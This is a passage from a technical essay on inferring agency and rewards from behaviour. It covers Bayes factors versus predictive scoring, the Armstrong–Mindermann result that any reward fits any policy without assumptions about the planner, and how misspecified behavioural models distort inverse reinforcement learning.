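| Answer | Which class did better | How far above chance the predictions are |
| Situations | Usually the recorded ones | The recorded ones or new ones |

The difference in the last row comes more from habit than from principle, since an observer can also compute a Bayes factor from records made in several environments. The differences in the other rows can make the two tests disagree outright.

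### A confident verdict on random moves

For the random path in the gridworld, the posterior probability of "device" was 0.92, but both the devices and the agents predicted the actions worse than uniform guessing. Guessing uniformly among four actions for 100 steps gives a total log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, while the devices scored 141.64 and the agents 144.11. The 0.92 reflects only the 2.5-nat difference between the devices and the agents.

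The calculation had to favour one of them, because Orseau and colleagues assume that every path comes from a device or an agent and nothing else. If we add pure chance as a third candidate and give all three equal priors, chance ends up with about 95% and "device" with less than 5%. (The paper's table of action counts adds up to only 99 moves. Chance would cost 137.2 nats on those, so the devices' real shortfall is probably nearer 4.4 nats than 3.0.)

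A system moving at random is also a device, since it responds to every input with the same four equal probabilities. The device mixture includes this rule, but it also spreads its weight over every other set of probabilities, which raises its log loss. If we instead use the same counts to choose the best probabilities for each context in hindsight, the devices' log loss falls to 118.4 nats, almost 19 better than chance. For example, the system happened to go right all four times when it had a wall ahead and "up" as its last action, so the fitted device predicts this with certainty. A test that fits and scores on the same moves would therefore report a clear pattern in pure noise.

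Averaging therefore kept the observer from accepting a false pattern, and comparing the predictions with chance would have prevented the observer from overrating their success. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) include random responding, perhaps with a bias towards one option, among their example models of human choice, because some participants press buttons without engaging with the task. They also insist that rival models should have a real chance of being right.

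### A rat that always finds food on the left

The opposite disagreement needs only one junction. A rat reaches it 20 times and turns left 18 times, and the food is always on the left. The hypothesis that the rat seeks food predicts this well. With the best-fitting error rate of 0.1, the score above chance is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 = 0.37 nats per choice

or about 7.4 nats in all. By the standard of MEG, the rat is clearly directed at food.

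Now compare two descriptions by Bayes' rule. In the first, the rat seeks food and errs at an unknown rate. In the second, it turns left with an unknown probability and food has nothing to do with it. If every value of the unknown number is equally likely beforehand, both give the record the probability

18! × 2! / 21! = 1/3990

so the Bayes factor is exactly 1. The two descriptions make the same prediction on every trial, so no way of holding out some of the 20 choices could separate them either. The high score was evidence against a rat that turns at random, and a habit of turning left beats that rat just as easily.

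Averaging also makes the evidence against chance a little weaker. A probability of 1/3990 is 5.6 nats better than coin tossing, rather than 7.4. The difference of 1.8 nats comes from not knowing the error rate in advance. Lotfi and colleagues call the corresponding multiplier, here about one sixth, the *Occam factor*. It is roughly the range of values still plausible after the data divided by the range allowed before.

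The tie depends on the priors. A rat that goes the wrong way more than half the time is hardly seeking food, so an observer might reasonably put a ceiling on the food-seeker's error rate. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the standard check, which is to recompute the Bayes factor over a range of priors. For the rat, with the habit's prior left as it was, this gives:

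| Highest error rate allowed for the food-seeker | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor in favour of seeking food | 1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

No ceiling raises the Bayes factor above about 4.2. A factor of 2 is justified, because the food hypothesis predicts which way the rat will turn, while a habit could have favoured either side. The rest comes from assuming that food-seeking rats are more reliable than rats following a habit. If the same ceiling, of a half or less, applies to habits, the Bayes factor is 2 whichever ceiling one picks, and thousands more trials with the food on the left would not change it.

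### Making the winning model act

Both tests can miss a fault that all the candidates share. Suppose the rat's two right turns were its first two choices. Neither the Bayes factor nor the score above chance would change, because both depend only on the number of left turns. But if we simulate either description many times, only one in 190 of the runs with exactly two right turns has both at the start. The rat was probably learning, and neither description includes learning.

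Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that every model comparison should include a simulation test. The researcher chooses a behavioural effect the model is supposed to explain, simulates the model with its best-fitting parameters, and checks whether the effect appears. If it doesn't, the model fails, even if it ranked first in the comparison. In their survey of about 300 papers, up to 82% of the modelling studies reported no such simulation.

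A simulation shows how a model can predict well and still fail. A simulated learner chooses repeatedly between two symbols, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 15 trials the two probabilities swap. The learner keeps a noisy running estimate of each symbol's value. One candidate model repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one. Another ignores rewards and tends to repeat its last choice. This second model predicts the learner's choices better because the learner also tends to choose the same symbol as on the previous trial. A one-step-ahead test gives the model the learner's actual last choice on every trial, so its predictions follow the learner through the swap. When the model has to continue from its own choices, it doesn't respond to the swap.

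The result of this check depends on which effect someone chooses to test. In a second comparison, Palminteri and colleagues fitted a value-learning model without the noise and a model that repeats a weighted average of recent choices. The value-learning model reproduced the swap but not how strongly each choice depended on the one before. The repeating model reproduced that dependence but not the swap, and it predicted choices better. Deciding which failure matters requires a view of what the model is for.

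A recent study of human learning shows how such a check can change the conclusion. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three actions was correct for each of two to six pictures. The established model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slower process that learns the value of each action from rewards. It reproduced the learning curves, but it also predicted that people with six pictures to learn would still tend to avoid their earlier mistakes, and they mostly did not. None of the variants with a reward-learning process corrected this prediction.

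The model that did reproduce the errors replaces the reward learner with a habit process, which strengthens whatever action the person has just taken, right or wrong. This process performs at chance on its own. It comes to favour good actions when combined with working memory, which does use the feedback and so makes those actions more frequent. "Pursues reward" can therefore be a good description of the whole person in this task, even though the habit process, the slow part of the mechanism, does not use reward. Collins's result is evidence against a particular theory of how people learn, but it does not show whether they want to be correct.

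Simulation can also expose a bad prior before there are any data, and *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends using it this way. If we draw devices at random from the gridworld's device mixture, a device's most probable action in a given context has an average probability of only 0.52. Most people would expect a device to be more regular. An observer who noticed this could give reliable devices more prior weight before making any comparison.

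None of this helps with the original rat, whose two turns came at no particular time. Simulated food-seekers and left-turners produce the same records, so both models pass, and only a change in the situation could distinguish them.

### Whether the answer belongs to the system or the observer

In these examples, the answer changed when the observer added chance to the list, capped an error rate or set aside some data for training. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary between it and its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition needs a commitment that the system itself doesn't supply, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

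An observer can treat a person and the stick they are using as one system, or the person alone as the system. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input counts as adaptive if adapting means any change in output, but not if it means a change in the policy itself. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having that temperature as its goal, so a further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. The Bayesian comparison uses the prior over rewards for this, and MEG uses the choice of target variables.

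Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that the view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They also think behaviour is the wrong place to look, since systems that behave the same way can work very differently inside. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes how it transforms information. This excludes systems that only react and systems that have memory but process it by a fixed rule.

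This condition would exclude a trained Go network whose weights no longer change, which Orseau and colleagues consider one of the clearest cases for a goal description. It is also unclear whether the condition avoids depending on the choice of frame. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats among the systems that merely react, and "bang-bang" thermostats among those with memory, although bang-bang control also means switching something fully on or off. The difference is presumably how much of the thermostat's internal state the description includes, which is the kind of choice Abel and colleagues have in mind.

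A better reply is that an answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what it is measured against, but it is a fact once that reference is chosen, and physics has rules for converting it from one frame to another. Agency has no such rules yet, but an observer can vary the frame and check which conclusions still hold. The odds against the circling system being an agent are 270 million to 1, so that conclusion would hold under a great many other priors, though not if the possible rewards included one for going in circles. The rat's Bayes factor stays between 1 and about 4 for any ceiling from 0.05 up, so its 20 choices leave the question open under all of those priors.

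Some frames are also worse than others by a standard anyone can check. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. On that principle, a frame that offers only the gridworld's devices and agents is a poor one for the random path, because all of them predict it worse than guessing does.

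## Inferring a reward when the agent's rationality is unknown

The calculations so far assumed that the behavioural model was known, except for one or two parameters such as an error rate. Now suppose a student sets her alarm every evening, then switches it off every morning and goes back to sleep. She may want to get up early but lack the willpower when drowsy, or she may want to sleep late and set the alarm out of misplaced guilt. To infer what she wants, an observer has to know how she departs from rationality, but the observer can only judge that by knowing what she wants.

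Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can infer an agent's reward and rationality together. They split behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, which sets statistical problems aside. Policies are deterministic, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

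### Any reward fits any policy

The central theorem shows that behaviour rules out no reward without assumptions about the planner. For any reward R and any policy π, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it is given. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π.

The ambiguity from unknown rationality is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal agent in different environments. More environments don't help here, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce the agent's behaviour in every one.

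The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does on the agent's behalf, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward.

To see why, take the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, along with its negative. Whatever the assistant gains under one it loses under the other, so its two regrets add up to the gap, and at least one is half the gap or more. Suppose the assistant must choose once between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. Choosing either one risks a regret of 2, and tossing a coin guarantees an expected regret of 1.

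*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that learn about a person from an archive of their past. If two possible worlds produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure fails at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is. In the paper's example, the two worlds share every message and report of feelings, and differ only in a preference about commitment that the person has not yet expressed. The bound holds only if the archives are indistinguishable, so it doesn't rule out learning someone's preferences in general.

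### Five explanations of one student

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate pairs* of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy. The *indifferent planner* returns the observed policy for every reward, so it can be paired with a reward of zero. The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for the rest. The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is paired with the negative of that reward.

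The student's policy covers two states, evening and morning, and two actions, having the alarm on or off. She chooses "on" in the evening and "off" in the morning. The table adds two less artificial pairs, and its last column shows what an assistant would do with the alarm if it maximised that row's reward.

| Pair | Evening reward (on, off) | Morning reward (on, off) | What the planner picks | Assistant's choice |
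|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | On, then off, for any reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | The higher reward | On, then off |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The lower reward | Off, then on |
| Weak-willed early riser | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | The higher in the evening, the lower in the morning | Always on |
| Guilty late sleeper | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | The lower in the evening, the higher in the morning | Always off |

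All five pairs produce "on" in the evening and "off" in the morning, and they lead to five different recommendations.

Each of these pairs gives the observed actions a probability of 1, so no predictive test can separate them, whether it uses Bayes' rule, held-out data or simulation, as with the rat that always found food on the left. Someone who only wants to predict when the alarm will ring can use any of the pairs. The choice matters when someone uses the reward without its planner, as an assistant would.

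The pairs make different predictions about what the student would do if she had a different reward, because the greedy planner would then act differently and the indifferent one would not. An observer can't test this from her ordinary behaviour alone, but could if they knew her reward on some other occasion.

### Why a preference for short descriptions does not help

The obvious objection is that these planners are contrived, and a preference for simple explanations should rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

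Suppose, to illustrate their argument with invented numbers, that the shortest program for a policy is 1,000 bits long. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy. If the instruction to do this takes 10 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 990 bits, because the pair and the instruction would then form a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits. The indifferent pair needs only the policy, a zero reward and an instruction to disregard the reward. If the zero reward and that instruction take 20 bits, the pair is 1,020 bits long, at most 30 more than the shortest possible pair. The other two degenerate pairs also add little to the length of the policy.

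The argument shows only that the degenerate pairs are longer than the shortest pair by at most the few bits needed to build them. Those bits can matter, because under the Solomonoff prior a pair that is 30 bits shorter is favoured by odds of about a billion to 1. If the reasonable explanation of the student were the shortest pair, simplicity could still favour it heavily over the indifferent one.

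A second result doesn't have this gap. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that produces from each reward the policy p would produce from the negative of that reward. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two changes cancel. Converting either pair into the other takes little more than two minus signs. The right pair isn't necessarily the shorter one, since a program that maximises benefits is about as long as one that minimises costs. The early riser and the late sleeper in the table are related in this way.

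One can also reverse a sign in two places in a scientific theory. This is harmless as long as scientists use both parts together to make predictions, because the two reversals cancel. An assistant that keeps the reward and discards the planner keeps one reversal without the other to cancel it.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the problem. The indifferent pair does well under a speed prior too, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not combinations of them. One could divide the states into two groups and use the indifferent construction in one and the greedy construction in the other, which allows any split of the complexity between planner and reward.

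All of this depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result is false in some languages, such as one in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true pair. They therefore restrict it to languages in which the conversions between pairs are short, a condition most people would accept. The choice of language usually matters less as data accumulate, because the wrong hypotheses begin to predict badly. More data don't reduce its influence here, because all the compatible pairs predict equally well.

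### Is the reasonable explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, though they present this as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. A pair is reasonable if it fits human judgements about rationality, which nobody has written down as a formula.

Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify more than the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs do. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each offer was due to this bias, and why the bias appeared to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, any pair implies how far the person falls short of the best choice in each situation. This shortfall is always zero for the indifferent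 and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair, but it would vary between situations for a reasonable pair.

They then argue that this information isn't already in the policy, because it depends on who is judging. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. People have also tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality, without success.

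These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy. If a brain produces behaviour by something like wanting things and planning for them imperfectly, the shortest program might do the same. The indifferent pair would then contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer. Showing that a reasonable pair contains information the policy lacks is also not enough, because every program for the policy contains such information, including the shortest.

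The conjecture is still plausible. A brain has many interacting parts, and the shortest program for its behaviour may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to decide which parts count as what the person wants and which as mistakes, and recording those decisions would take extra bits. But this can't be checked, because nobody has the shortest program for a human policy. The argument about reversed signs doesn't rely on the conjecture, because it applies even if the reasonable pair is the shortest.

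### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. They compare this with the philosopher David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must already share such assumptions. They hope that a few simple ones would be enough to infer the rest from data.

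Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, in effect let a language model supply one. Developers commonly train language models with a reward inferred from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual formula gives everybody the same rationality parameter β. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own value,

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

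where D is the judging model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and k and θ are constants. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, using artificial feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. With the same fixed β for every choice, the trained model gave the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time, since a uniform β can't change which answer the majority favours. With individual β values, it gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training, because three biased choices with a β of 0.02 affect the reward less than one unbiased choice with a β of 0.98.

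The improvement depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 types it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points, but for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. For some types the judge's scores had the wrong sign, a practical case of the sign problem, and the team corrected them using 20 labelled examples per type, which came from outside the behaviour. The questions had agreed right answers, whereas nobody can look up whether the student ought to get up early. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a model reinterprets what people chose.

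### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator in small gridworlds with seven rewarded squares. Some were short-sighted, some were tempted by nearby rewards, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the twelve also acted noisily. In one method, they trained a neural network designed to imitate planning on 7,000 policies whose rewards were known, then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards behind 1,000 further policies.

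A second method used no known rewards. It began with a planner network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring the true reward earned as a share of the maximum. Averaged over all demonstrators, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the second method scored 86.4%. With the same kind of network, assuming an optimal demonstrator gave 67.0%, and assuming a noisily rational one gave 79.7%.

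They also tested how well each planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, known in advance | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Joint fit from a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint fit from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

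The method that predicted actions best inferred an almost worthless reward, and the one that predicted them worst inferred the best reward. Several moves often tie for best in these grids, so a flexible network may gain accuracy by learning how the demonstrator breaks ties, which has nothing to do with the reward. The joint fit from scratch earned the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred reward hardly depended on the demonstrator. This result is close to the indifferent planner, but it came from ordinary training rather than deliberate construction.

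The gap between 98.1% and 86.9% comes from replacing exact planning with a network that approximates it. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid much of the loss by leaving out the planner and training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which both are known. The network recovers nearly all the available reward on the same gridworlds.

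In experiments with a simulated robot arm, some demonstrators gestured towards where an object should go without picking it up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. Other demonstrators consistently headed for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The network could still infer the goal as long as each wrong destination corresponded to only one goal. An observer that has seen how a demonstrator behaves under enough known rewards can infer a new reward even if the demonstrator acts to minimise it.

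This approach answers the theorem because it tests the planner on more than one reward, whereas the student's ordinary behaviour shows the planner working with only one. An observer might watch her on mornings when she has a flight to catch. If she still switches the alarm off, she probably gives in to drowsiness on other mornings too. But the observer has assumed that she wants to catch her flights and that she decides the same way when less is at stake. Schwarzer and colleagues likewise require behaviour in training and in use to come from the same distribution. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people may have different biases in different tasks.

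### Assuming that the agent is nearly rational

The near-optimal start in the second method is also an assumption, and it matters a great deal, since the result without it was 2.6%. It removes the sign problem by favouring a demonstrator who pursues a reward over one who works against its negative. It doesn't rule out a reward function that rewards whatever the agent does, because the agent is perfectly rational under that function. Shah and colleagues excluded such functions separately by letting the reward depend only on the square.

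Assuming the student is nearly rational favours the greedy pair, in which she likes the alarm on in the evening and off in the morning, so her weakness of will is treated as a preference. The assumption is most reliable when people are good at what they are doing, and least reliable when their mistakes are systematic.

A compromise is to allow only a few specific kinds of irrationality and estimate how strong each one is. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for language models playing games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. The reward has weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The planner has five adjustable features:

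- how closely choices follow their calculated values
- how much future rewards count
- how often the model looks only one step ahead
- a tendency to repeat or avoid the last action
- how often it picks at random

The first of these can't be negative, so the planner may make mistakes but can't systematically prefer worse actions, which excludes the reversed pair. A planner that stores an arbitrary policy is also excluded. The same behaviour can still have more than one explanation. A small contribution to the common pot may mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's interests, or that it doesn't plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit. Abels and colleagues use a joint probability distribution over the planner's parameters and the preferences, so the estimated preferences reflect uncertainty about the planner.

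They also make the weights add up to one, which removes the ambiguity of scale between reward and randomness. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, establish necessary and sufficient conditions for an observer to recover both the reward and the degree of rationality in competitive games when the scale is fixed this way.

The models that Abels and colleagues fitted in one game kept some of their predictive value in the others, but by the theorem, this can't confirm the division into preferences and flaws. Better evidence comes from instructing the models under study to adopt 23 different sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. The inferred weights broadly matched the intended priorities, with some divergences. A divergence could mean that the method inferred the wrong preferences or that the model didn't adopt the ones it was given.

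### Evidence from inside the agent

Two agents with the same policy can compute it differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand but whose opponent, Bob, is betting as though his were stronger. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but in this situation both lead her to call.

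An observer who knew Alice's algorithm could tell what she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she is after Bob. But the observer must know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. A brain has no labels, and it may have no separate part that corresponds to a preference, so the observer needs further assumptions to interpret it.

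An observer could also ask the student what she wants. If she says she wishes she got up earlier, most people would take that as good evidence that she is a weak-willed early riser. That inference assumes that she usually knows what she wants and tells the truth about it. Without this assumption, her statement doesn't favour one pair over another, because speaking is an action too, and the indifferent planner can produce her words as easily as it switches off her alarm. The assumption is a modest one to make about most people. Her use of the alarm can't distinguish the early riser from the late sleeper, but with this assumption her words can.

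## How a wrong assumption about the agent produces a wrong reward

An observer can avoid the ambiguity between rewards and planners by assuming a single behavioural model. If the model is wrong, a problem researchers call *misspecification*, the error carries over into the inferred reward.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 now or wait two steps for a reward of 10. Its discount factor is 0.5, so the later reward is worth only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to it, and it takes the 4. An observer knows that the immediate reward is 4 and wants to infer the later one, r, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Taking the 4 is then optimal only if 0.81 × r is less than 4, so the observer concludes that r is below 4.94.

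If the agent chooses noisily, the observer can estimate the reward more precisely, but the estimate is still wrong. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a rationality parameter β of 1 chooses an option worth 4 over one it values at 2.5 with log-odds of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, or 82% of the time. From that frequency, the observer solves 4 − 0.81 × r = 1.5 and gets r = 3.09.

This reward predicts the agent's choices perfectly, so more observations of the same choice would never expose the mistake. But it would mislead a helper who chooses for the agent with a discount factor of 0.9. The helper would take the 4, although waiting is worth 8.1 under the true reward at that discount factor. A helper who used the agent's own discount factor would be right to take the 4. Whether a helper should be more patient than the agent is a normative question, but a helper with the wrong reward would not know that the choice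 depends on it.

### Options the agent did not know about

A nurse walks from her ward to the canteen every day. The route through a side door takes 3 steps and the route round takes 9, and each step lowers her reward by 1. She goes round because she thinks the door is locked, but it isn't. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked concludes that using the door would lower her reward by at least 6 more than the steps alone. Both explanations predict every walk she takes, so testing predictions can't reveal the observer's mistake here either. A helper that planned her route from the observer's conclusion would keep sending her the long way.

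*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. An observer who assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts in a flashy packet.

They simulated such mistakes in four 20-by-20 grids, each with lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best path among those she was aware of. An observer then inferred her reward by Bayes' rule, assuming that she had chosen from a different set of paths. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on this inference instead of one based on the correct set.

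The median regret was 0 in all five classes of mistake tested, so the mistakes often did no harm. The worst class by far was the one where the person didn't know about the best path, and the person's and observer's sets each contained paths that the other lacked. Regret in that class could be ten times the maximum in the two most similar classes. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst one in the observer's set, and the observer infers the opposite of what the person wants.

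In a fifth grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and every such path open to her crossed lava. The observer wrongly assumed she had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. This small error produced a regret of 0.67.

The observer gets a clear warning only when the person does something the observer thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues leave those cases out, since the observer could fall back on a safe policy. But someone who knows of fewer options than the observer supposes will never trigger that warning, because the observer already considers everything she might choose possible.

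### Measuring how wrong a reward is

A general theory of these mistakes needs a measure of the distance between two rewards. The ordinary distance between their numbers will not do. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal and the ranking of policies not at all, whereas a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same numbers and rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a *STARC distance*, which takes three steps to compute:

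1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, pick the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length (the square root of that sum), so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

In an environment with one state and three actions, shaping can only add a constant, so the first step subtracts the average. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and then 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Here is how some other rewards compare with them:

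| Rewards for the three actions | Distance from 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. In the second row, the best action is correct but the distance is still 0.5, because the measure also counts mistakes about the other actions. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, which are at right angles to each other. But their formula gives 0.71 for right angles and 0.5 for 60 degrees, so 0.5 is a large error but a little less bad than they suggest.

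This measure is useful because it gives both an upper and a lower bound on the most true reward someone can lose by changing to a policy that scores higher under the wrong reward. That worst possible loss is small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. Any other measure with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

### Which mistakes leave the reward intact

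Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the one that the agent really follows. The agent has a reward R and behaves according to g(R). The observer looks for a reward R′ that would explain this behaviour under the assumed model, so that f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

- whenever f(R′) = g(R), the distance between R′ and R is at most ε
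- whenever f turns two rewards into the same policy, they are at most ε apart
- f can produce every policy that g can produce
- f and g are different

The first condition is the most important, and the second excludes models that would be too ambiguous even if they were correct. The third determines whether testing predicted actions can expose a wrong model. If it holds, some reward always makes the wrong model fit the behaviour exactly, so the test can't detect the error. Otherwise, the observer may see behaviour that no reward can explain under that model, which is evidence that the model is wrong.

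For the two noisy models, Skalse and Abate prove a necessary and sufficient condition for robustness. The real agent must act exactly as the assumed agent would if it had a slightly different reward. Formally, some function t must change each reward by at most ε and satisfy g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R. If the condition holds, the observer infers t(R), or a reward at distance 0 from it, so the error is at most ε. Conversely, if the model is robust, we can define t(R) as whatever the observer infers from g(R).

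A wrong value of β (called the temperature) is the simplest mistake that can be harmless. An agent with a β of 2 acts just like an agent with a β of 1 and twice the reward. An observer who assumes 1 therefore infers the doubled reward, which ranks policies correctly. But the mistake is harmless only if all the rewards can scale together. In the opening example, the observer already knows that the immediate reward is 4. An agent with a β of 2 would take the immediate reward with log-odds of 2 × 1.5 = 3. An observer who has the right discount factor but assumes a β of 1 would solve 4 − 0.25 × r = 3 and infer a delayed reward r of 4 instead of 10.

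Few other mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones preserve the full ranking of policies and which preserve at least the optimal policies:

| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the ranking | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
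| Soft-optimal | A wrong weight on randomness | Some, but with no simple description |

The cart in the corridor illustrates the most generous entry. Suppose it makes random errors and presses right nine times in ten in every cell. An observer who assumes the cart is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that right is better than left by ln 9, or about 2.2, in every cell, when the true differences are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5. The observer correctly infers that the cart should go right, but can't tell which of its mistakes lose the most reward.

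Assuming the wrong one of the two noisy models can also produce a wrong reward, although both leave the same ambiguity when they are correct. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single prize worth 1, and another leads to a room with ten prizes worth 0.5 each. The agent may take only one prize, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the first door is better. But a soft-optimal agent also values having ten ways to choose, so the second room is worth 0.5 + ln 10 = 2.8 to it, and it picks the second door 84% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, and knows that the first prize is worth 1, infers that each of the ten is worth 2.8, which explains the agent's behaviour perfectly but wrongly makes the second door the better one.

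### A slightly wrong discount factor or map

All three standard models fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition rule. The 2023 paper proved this under a strict standard, which requires the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. It suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give nearly correct results. The 2024 paper showed instead that, however close the assumed and true discount factors are, the error can reach a STARC distance of 0.5, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes.

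The argument uses pairs of rewards that make the agent behave identically. The observer must give the same answer for both, so if the two rewards are more than 2ε apart, the answer is more than ε from at least one of them. The detour by way of a stop, described earlier, gives such a pair even when the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Adding 900 for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but the observer calculates that it makes the detour worth 10 more.

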